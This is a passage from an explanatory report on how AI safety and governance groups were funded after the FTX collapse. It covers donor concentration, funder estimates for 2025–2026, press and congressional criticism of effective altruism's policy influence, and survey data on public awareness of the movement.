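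A dispute in 2024 showed how a dominant donor can affect the others. In comments on Open Philanthropy's review, a user reported that an AI safety project had been discussing a grant with Open Philanthropy when it received $200,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy then offered the amount needed for the project's low-end budget, minus $200,000. The user apologized for having wrongly believed that Open Philanthropy had broken a promise, but the complaint about incentives remained. The project had no more money than if the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given nothing, and Open Philanthropy had $200,000 more to spend on its own priorities. Donors who expect this have little reason to give to anything Open Philanthropy might support.

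Nanda thought such deductions could be reasonable, because a project may be worth funding at $100,000 but grow too fast with $200,000. Oliver Habryka, who had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on grants, suggested that two funders who prefer different budgets for a project settle on the midpoint. If one prefers $100,000 and the other $200,000, the project would get $150,000, and each funder's preference would have some effect. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that it was wrong to deduct the full amount after agreeing to fund something, but wanted to know more about the case.

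Berger responded to the broader worry by saying that Open Philanthropy's grantees disagree deeply about how likely AI catastrophes are and how to prevent them, and that Open Philanthropy was trying to bring in more funders. The disagreement is real, but it does not solve the financial problem, because groups with opposing views can still lose their income at the same time if they share a funder.

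The Future Fund arguably never offered AI governance groups much independence from Open Philanthropy, because the two funders had close ties and the Future Fund spent little on governance. Most of these groups depended on Open Philanthropy before FTX arrived, so the collapse mainly took away the prospect of a second large donor.

The figures in the table support this to some extent. Open Philanthropy supplied 57% of the total in 2023, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave an unusually large amount, and 79% in 2024. Its dominance grew most in the second year after the collapse. Five new grantmakers appeared in 2023, but four of them together planned to give only $8.5 million to $9.7 million that year. Tallinn, already a major donor, was the main funder of the largest.

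### Concentration and fast grants in 2026

Funding has since grown so much that the 2023 shortage looks brief. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates what each large funder gave to AI safety, including policy work, in 2025 and may give in 2026. It lists Open Philanthropy under its new name, Coefficient Giving.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400M | $1B |
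| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250M |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30M | $100M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $30M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Manifund | $6M | $6M |

Coefficient Giving gave about three quarters of the 2025 total in this table. If the forecasts are right, its share will fall to 57% in 2026, about the same as Open Philanthropy's in 2023. The forecasts are rough. The one for Longview, for instance, doubles the amount Longview had directed by June, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

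The OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a policy group that accepts its grants would depend on the value of a company it may want governments to regulate. Donations from Anthropic's shareholders would raise the same problem. People in effective altruism expect these donations to be large, and by December 2025 they were discussing an EA Forum post called *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* The argument for giving early is that a dollar goes further while money is scarce, which was also true in 2023, when few donors were able to act on it. If Anthropic's shareholders become major donors, AI governance groups will depend less on Moskovitz and Tuna, but a fall in the value of AI companies could reduce several of their grants at once.

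Fast grants are returning too, though on a much smaller scale than in 2022. Manifund still lets individual regrantors make their own decisions and can approve a grant within days. It made 234 grants in 2025, averaging about $26,000. BlueDot Impact began making quick grants to new projects in 2026 and expects to give $4 million. Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced that year, plans four rounds a year and about $20 million in grants, with money from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. The Future Fund's regrantors committed $31 million in four months, about 15 times Manifund's current rate.

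Slower grantmaking would not have saved the Future Fund's grantees. A slower fund with the same donors would have gone bankrupt on the same day, and its applicants might have waited longer for money that never came. Fast decisions do make it easier to fund weak projects, which was Berger's complaint about the FTX period. That risk may now be greater at the largest funder, which expects to give two and a half times as much in 2026 as in 2025, with about 70 people working on AI safety.

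## The damage to credibility in the press and in politics

The FTX collapse gave critics of AI governance groups an argument that some critics still use in 2026, but there is little sign that it made governments stop listening to these groups in 2023. The critics made three charges, which people often treated as one: that the groups had taken stolen money, that leaders of effective altruism had vouched for Bankman-Fried or ignored warnings about him, and that a few like-minded donors had too much influence over AI policy. The first two charges depended on FTX and applied to a limited number of people and organizations. Political reporting on these groups in 2023 focused mainly on the third, which had little to do with FTX.

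### First reactions in November 2022

*Why Sam Bankman-Fried’s FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022), a *Fortune* newsletter column that mixed reporting with opinion, appeared four days after the bankruptcy filing. Kahn warned that the scandal could hurt AI safety research by reducing its funding, and that disillusionment with effective altruism could put talented students off the field.

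Kahn also described a dispute between two groups of researchers. Those in AI safety, as people then used the term, wanted to stop very powerful future systems from destroying humanity. Those in AI ethics studied harm from existing systems, such as software that leads police to arrest the wrong person. The same newsletter reported a typical AI ethics finding from researchers at Stanford and three other universities, who had tested the image generator Stable Diffusion. White men probably appeared in 56% of its training images labelled "software developer", but in 99% of the images it produced when asked for one.

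Many AI ethics researchers thought that money should go to problems like this instead of hypothetical future ones, so they had little reason to regret the loss of FTX's grants. According to Kahn, most prominent safety researchers were white men, while the ethics field probably had more women and people of colour. He partly agreed with the critics. He doubted that AI capable of threatening civilization was close, but he wanted people to prepare in case he was wrong. He also saw no reason for the two fields to be opponents, since both try to make AI systems do what people want.

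The column is better evidence that this dispute existed than that FTX made it worse. Kahn described the split as already "increasingly entrenched and bitter", and he quoted no AI ethics researchers. He also wrote that the Future Fund's $160 million in pledges included a lot of AI safety research, although AI had made up only about 15% of the fund's commitments in June. His fear about students did not come true the following year, when the training programme SERI MATS had more than seven applicants for every place. But the collapse gave the critics a new argument, because FTX's customers had lost access to their savings and some of that money had apparently gone to research on dangers that might never arise.

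Bankman-Fried was one of the Democratic Party's largest donors in the 2022 election cycle. He gave about $40 million, mostly to Democrats and groups that supported them. A political action committee that he funded spent more than $10 million to support Carrick Flynn, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford and Georgetown, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in Oregon. Flynn lost in May 2022. Although the committee's stated concern was preventing pandemics, the race publicly connected Bankman-Fried, effective altruism and an AI governance researcher six months before FTX failed.

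That connection became a liability after the bankruptcy. Prosecutors alleged that Bankman-Fried had used customer deposits to make more than $100 million in political donations, some in other people's names. The FTX estate asked politicians to return what they had received. Members of Congress who received these requests had reason to be wary of other people from the same network.

### The charge about stolen money

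This charge was strongest against groups that had received large grants and said little about them. The clearest example is the Center for AI Safety, which, according to the FTX estate, would not explain how it had used its grant. A group that wants AI companies to be open about risks invites criticism if it will not discuss its largest donor. Grantees could not assume that their grants came from honest profits, because FTX had mixed customers' money with its own. The charge did not apply to GovAI, which apparently had no FTX grant, or to Open Philanthropy.

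Grantees could reply that nobody had shown they knew about the fraud. ARC and Effective Ventures had a better reply, because they gave the money back, but they did so only after the Bletchley summit. For most of 2023, grantees could say little more than that they had acted in good faith. By 2026 they could also point out that FTX's customers had recovered more than the dollar value of their claims.

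### The charge about endorsements and warnings

In March 2022, MacAskill texted Elon Musk about a possible joint purchase of Twitter with Bankman-Fried. Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried, and MacAskill replied "Very much so!" The exchange became public that September through a lawsuit between Musk and Twitter. In March 2023, *Time* magazine reported that MacAskill, Beckstead and other leaders had heard complaints about Bankman-Fried years earlier. Some came from people who had left Alameda in 2018 and considered him untrustworthy and careless about normal business controls.

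This is serious evidence of poor judgement by a handful of people. Most researchers at AI governance groups had never met Bankman-Fried and had no say in whether the movement embraced him. GovAI had a closer connection than most only because MacAskill and Beckstead were trustees of its fiscal sponsor.

Within days of the collapse, MacAskill replied on Twitter that if people at FTX had deceived others and committed fraud, they had "entirely abandoned the principles" of effective altruism. He cited passages in which he and the philosopher Toby Ord had warned against justifying present harm by future good. Kahn pointed out that these passages relied partly on the utilitarian argument that bad publicity would do more damage to the larger cause. That argument is a weak safeguard against fraud because it is unlikely to deter someone who doesn't expect to get caught.

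The leaders' defenders had a stronger argument about timing. FTX opened in 2019, so complaints from 2018 can't have been about the theft of its customers' money. Professional investors who had put large sums into the company also missed the fraud, and the investigation that Effective Ventures commissioned found no evidence that anyone there had known about it. These points are a good defense against an accusation of complicity but a much weaker one against an accusation of carelessness, since a charity that has heard that a donor is untrustworthy has good reason to check him more thoroughly than it would check a stranger.

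### The charge about a few donors

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, according to a summary by Fortune (2023). The article described the fellows as part of a network that wanted Washington to focus on AI's long-term risks. Critics feared that this would distract Congress from more immediate problems.

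The article was part of a series. *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies the article's author as Brendan Bordelon, who covered technology industry lobbying, and describes the series as an investigation of groups affiliated with AI safety and effective altruism. Other outlets also covered the story. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* focused on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs a fellowship programme for people who want to work on technology policy in government. It also discussed the role of RAND, a large think tank, in President Biden's AI policy. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

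Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the newspaper that the AI industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and that this was a conflict of interest. In his view, fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

Stretton's description was not quite right, because Open Philanthropy is not an AI company, but it did have ties to AI companies. It gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. His wife, Daniela Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic. Horizon's model is also less unusual than the coverage implied. Congress has relied for decades on fellows paid by outside bodies such as scientific societies, partly because it employs few technical experts of its own. However, a scientific society usually has less at stake in a specific AI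 law.

Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner. The reply answers the suspicion that Horizon picks people for their opinions. But a programme without a political test can still attract mostly people who share its funder's concerns, because they are most likely to hear about it and want to apply.

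The fellowships could also have lasting effects. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that every fellow who had completed the programme had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge, which was recommending Horizon to donors, saw this as a success, but a critic could cite the same figure to argue that one year's salary from a donor buys a much longer presence in government.

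Members of effective altruism disagreed about the Politico report. The EA Forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon fellowship and EA* began with a complaint that the article made Open Philanthropy look sinister mainly by implication. One commenter accused Politico of a history of bad faith but thought there was a real problem. He cited Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development and had written that many effective altruist organizations would not fund public campaigns for a pause because they feared losing influence with AI companies. Elmore thought the funders were too gentle with the industry. Some press reports made nearly the opposite criticism, that the funders were helping the industry by exaggerating what its products might do.

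The central facts in this reporting did not depend on FTX, because the money came from Open Philanthropy. The scandal probably affected the tone, because a reporter in 2023 could introduce effective altruism as the movement Bankman-Fried had belonged to. If FTX had stayed solvent, Open Philanthropy would still have funded the same fellows at the same salaries, and FTX might have paid for additional fellows.

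The connection to FTX was more direct in London. Politico's European edition ran a similar story in September 2023 that linked Rishi Sunak's new interest in AI safety to people connected with effective altruism. That month the Frontier AI Taskforce, set up by the British government to test advanced AI systems, named the Center for AI Safety and ARC's testing team among its first partners. ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, joined its advisory board. FTX had funded both organizations, so journalists could connect the scandal directly to the government's advisers. The taskforce also had good technical reasons to choose ARC's team, which had already tested GPT-4.

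### Did the public notice?

Very few Americans knew what effective altruism was before the collapse, and surveys do not show any clear increase afterwards. Rethink Priorities, which is itself part of the movement, asked US adults about it several times:

| Survey | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Probably had heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (6,130 people) | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3%, or about 1% by a stricter test |
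| July to September 2024 (4,890 people) | 12% | 1–2%, or under 1% by a stricter test |
| February to April 2025 (about 5,600 people) | 12% | 1–2%, or about 1% by a stricter test |

The first row comes from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and a later summary of it. The 2024 sample size comes from Rethink Priorities' first Pulse survey.

The large gap between the columns exists because people often claim to know a term that only sounds familiar. In the 2025 survey, Rethink Priorities found that 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term its researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people to explain effective altruism in their own words. YouGov surveyed 1,000 people in 2023 without such checks and reported that 22% of Americans were familiar with the movement. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023), a response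 from Rethink Priorities, called this result "exceptionally unlikely to be true". It also warned that small changes are hard to detect when so few people know the term.

In 2025, 65% to 70% of Americans who knew about effective altruism had a positive view of it, and 20% to 28% had a negative one. Those who had also heard of FTX gave the movement a lower average rating, 4.4 compared with 5.6 on the stricter test of awareness. The scandal may have caused this difference, but people who follow the news closely enough to know about FTX may also have read other criticism. The comparison also rests on only about 56 answers, or 1% of 5,600 people.

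By then the scandal was fading from memory. Only 16% of respondents had heard of FTX, down three percentage points from 2024, while 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried and 4% had heard of Open Philanthropy.

These surveys provide little evidence about the people who mattered most to AI governance groups. Awareness of effective altruism was higher among people with more education, and higher still among those who had attended certain elite universities. Congressional staff, journalists and civil servants are probably much more likely than the average American to know about both FTX and effective altruism. Nobody appears to have published a survey of their opinions before and after the collapse.

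The groups hoped to recruit students, and Rethink Priorities interviewed some on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023. Of the 233 who had encountered effective altruism, only 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried when asked what it meant or how they had heard of it. The question was not about whether the scandal had changed their minds, so some could easily have become more sceptical without mentioning it.

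### Damage inside the movement

The collapse had a larger effect on people already in the effective altruism movement. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results* reports answers from 1,312 members in December 2022. On a ten-point scale, their average satisfaction with the community was about half a point lower than what they remembered from before the crisis. About 31% had lost substantial trust in the movement's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. Fewer, 25%, said the crisis had given them concerns about the movement's principles.

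The sample probably contains too many committed members, as Rethink Priorities acknowledged. People who left in anger may not have answered, although others may have answered because they were angry. Members who prioritized long-term risks, including AI, were less worried than those who cared more about present-day problems such as global poverty, so trust probably fell less among people who worked on AI governance than in the movement as a whole.

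Changes in behaviour suggest more damage than the satisfaction scores do:

- The movement's newsletter had gained an average of 289 subscribers a month from June 2020 until the collapse. From December 2022 to September 2023 it lost an average of 153 a month.
- New pledges through Giving What We Can fell by about 70% in 2023.
- EA Funds had about 10% fewer donors in early 2023 than a year before, and about 20% fewer by September.
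- Donations to EA Funds in the first nine months of 2023 were 23% lower than in the same months of 2022. They had already fallen sharply from 2021.

These figures come from the organizations' public dashboards, and FTX is only one possible explanation for them. The Centre for Effective Altruism did less outreach in 2023, MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* had brought the movement unusual publicity in the second half of 2022, and donations had started to decline before FTX failed. 80,000 Hours, an important source of recruits for AI work, saw no large drop in its own figures.

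The damage may also have changed what people called themselves more than what they did. In a smaller follow-up survey of 398 members at the end of 2023, 31% said they had stopped using the name "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects, and only 6% said they had permanently stopped promoting them. The Legal Priorities Project's move away from longtermist language fits this pattern.

### What officials did in 2023

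Governments kept asking people from this network for help. Sunak responded publicly to the extinction statement within days. GovAI's staff advised his government on the Bletchley summit, and the taskforce worked with two organizations that FTX had funded. In Washington, RAND, which was partly funded by Open Philanthropy, contributed to Biden's AI policy, and congressional offices continued to accept Horizon's fellows.

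This is good evidence that the collapse did not lead officials to shun these groups. It does not rule out some loss of credibility, because officials rarely announce a decision not to invite someone. Some officials may not have known that FTX had funded the groups they consulted. Demand for advice also grew so quickly after ChatGPT that invitations could have increased even if officials, on average, trusted the groups less. The field was so small that a government seeking expert help on catastrophic risks had few alternatives.

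A few signs suggest that credibility suffered. The Legal Priorities Project reported that academics and policymakers had become less receptive to explicitly longtermist work. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism had heard that people working in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX, although one staff member guessed that these people overestimated how much outsiders cared.

The most concrete objection from politicians was about how AI safety research was funded and reviewed. In December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency in charge of a new AI safety institute, about its plan to fund research at outside organizations. Politico reported that RAND was to receive some of the money. The legislators asked how the agency would choose recipients and complained that AI safety research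 often lacked rigorous outside review. Their criticism of a small field whose members mostly cited one another would have applied equally without FTX.

On this evidence, the scandal probably made some conversations harder and encouraged groups to avoid the language of effective altruism, but they lost much less influence from it in 2023 than they gained from ChatGPT. This conclusion could be wrong if many officials avoided these groups without saying so.

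### How critics use the association in 2026

Opponents of AI regulation now use Bankman-Fried to discredit its supporters. In *Sam Bankman-Fried Is the Spiritual (and Financial) Godfather of Anthropic AI*, an opinion piece published on the conservative site HotAir on 18 September 2026, Strom (2026) argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the groups calling for AI regulation belong to one circle that came out of effective altruism. Strom called this circle a "clan" and dismissed its claims of independence as "entirely made up". He also compared Amodei's support for AI rules with Bankman-Fried's support for cryptocurrency regulation, and reproduced a social media post that accused Amodei of copying Bankman-Fried's tactics to obtain a "regulatory monopoly".

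Bankman-Fried was a major early investor in Anthropic, and many people in AI safety know one another through effective altruism, but FTX no longer has a stake in the company. It is reasonable to worry that a large AI company might support rules that burden its smaller rivals. That worry would be equally strong if a pension fund had bought the shares in 2022 instead, so Strom's comparison with Bankman-Fried makes Anthropic look worse without adding much evidence about its proposals.

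A similar commentary followed in the *Washington Examiner* on 30 September. The subtitle of *Effective altruism* (Carroll, 2026) called the movement "the atheist religion of the global tech elite", and the newspaper filed the piece under both Anthropic and Bankman-Fried. Manifund's hiring of Caroline Ellison had brought FTX back into the news earlier that month.

Critics may be returning to the subject because effective altruism is richer than it has been for years. Donations rose from $1.2 billion in 2024 to about $2 billion in 2025, according to *The Effective Altruists Reportedly Have Their Mojo Back Thanks to AI* (Pearl, 2026), a Gizmodo article based largely on a *Financial Times* report. Pearl attributes these figures to Giving What We Can, but they are so large that they probably cover giving across the wider movement. The charity's chief executive, Sjir Hoeijmakers, said it had taken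 "a hit from FTX" and had "more than recovered".

Much of the expected money depends on Anthropic. More than 60 of its current and former employees have signed Giving What We Can's pledge to donate 10% of their income, and its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their fortunes. According to Pearl, analysts expect the company's planned stock market listing to add about $15 billion a year to American charitable giving. How much of this would go to AI policy is unclear. But an Anthropic shareholder paying for a fellow in a congressional office would be a much clearer case of the conflict of interest Stretton described than Open Philanthropy's grants were in 2023.
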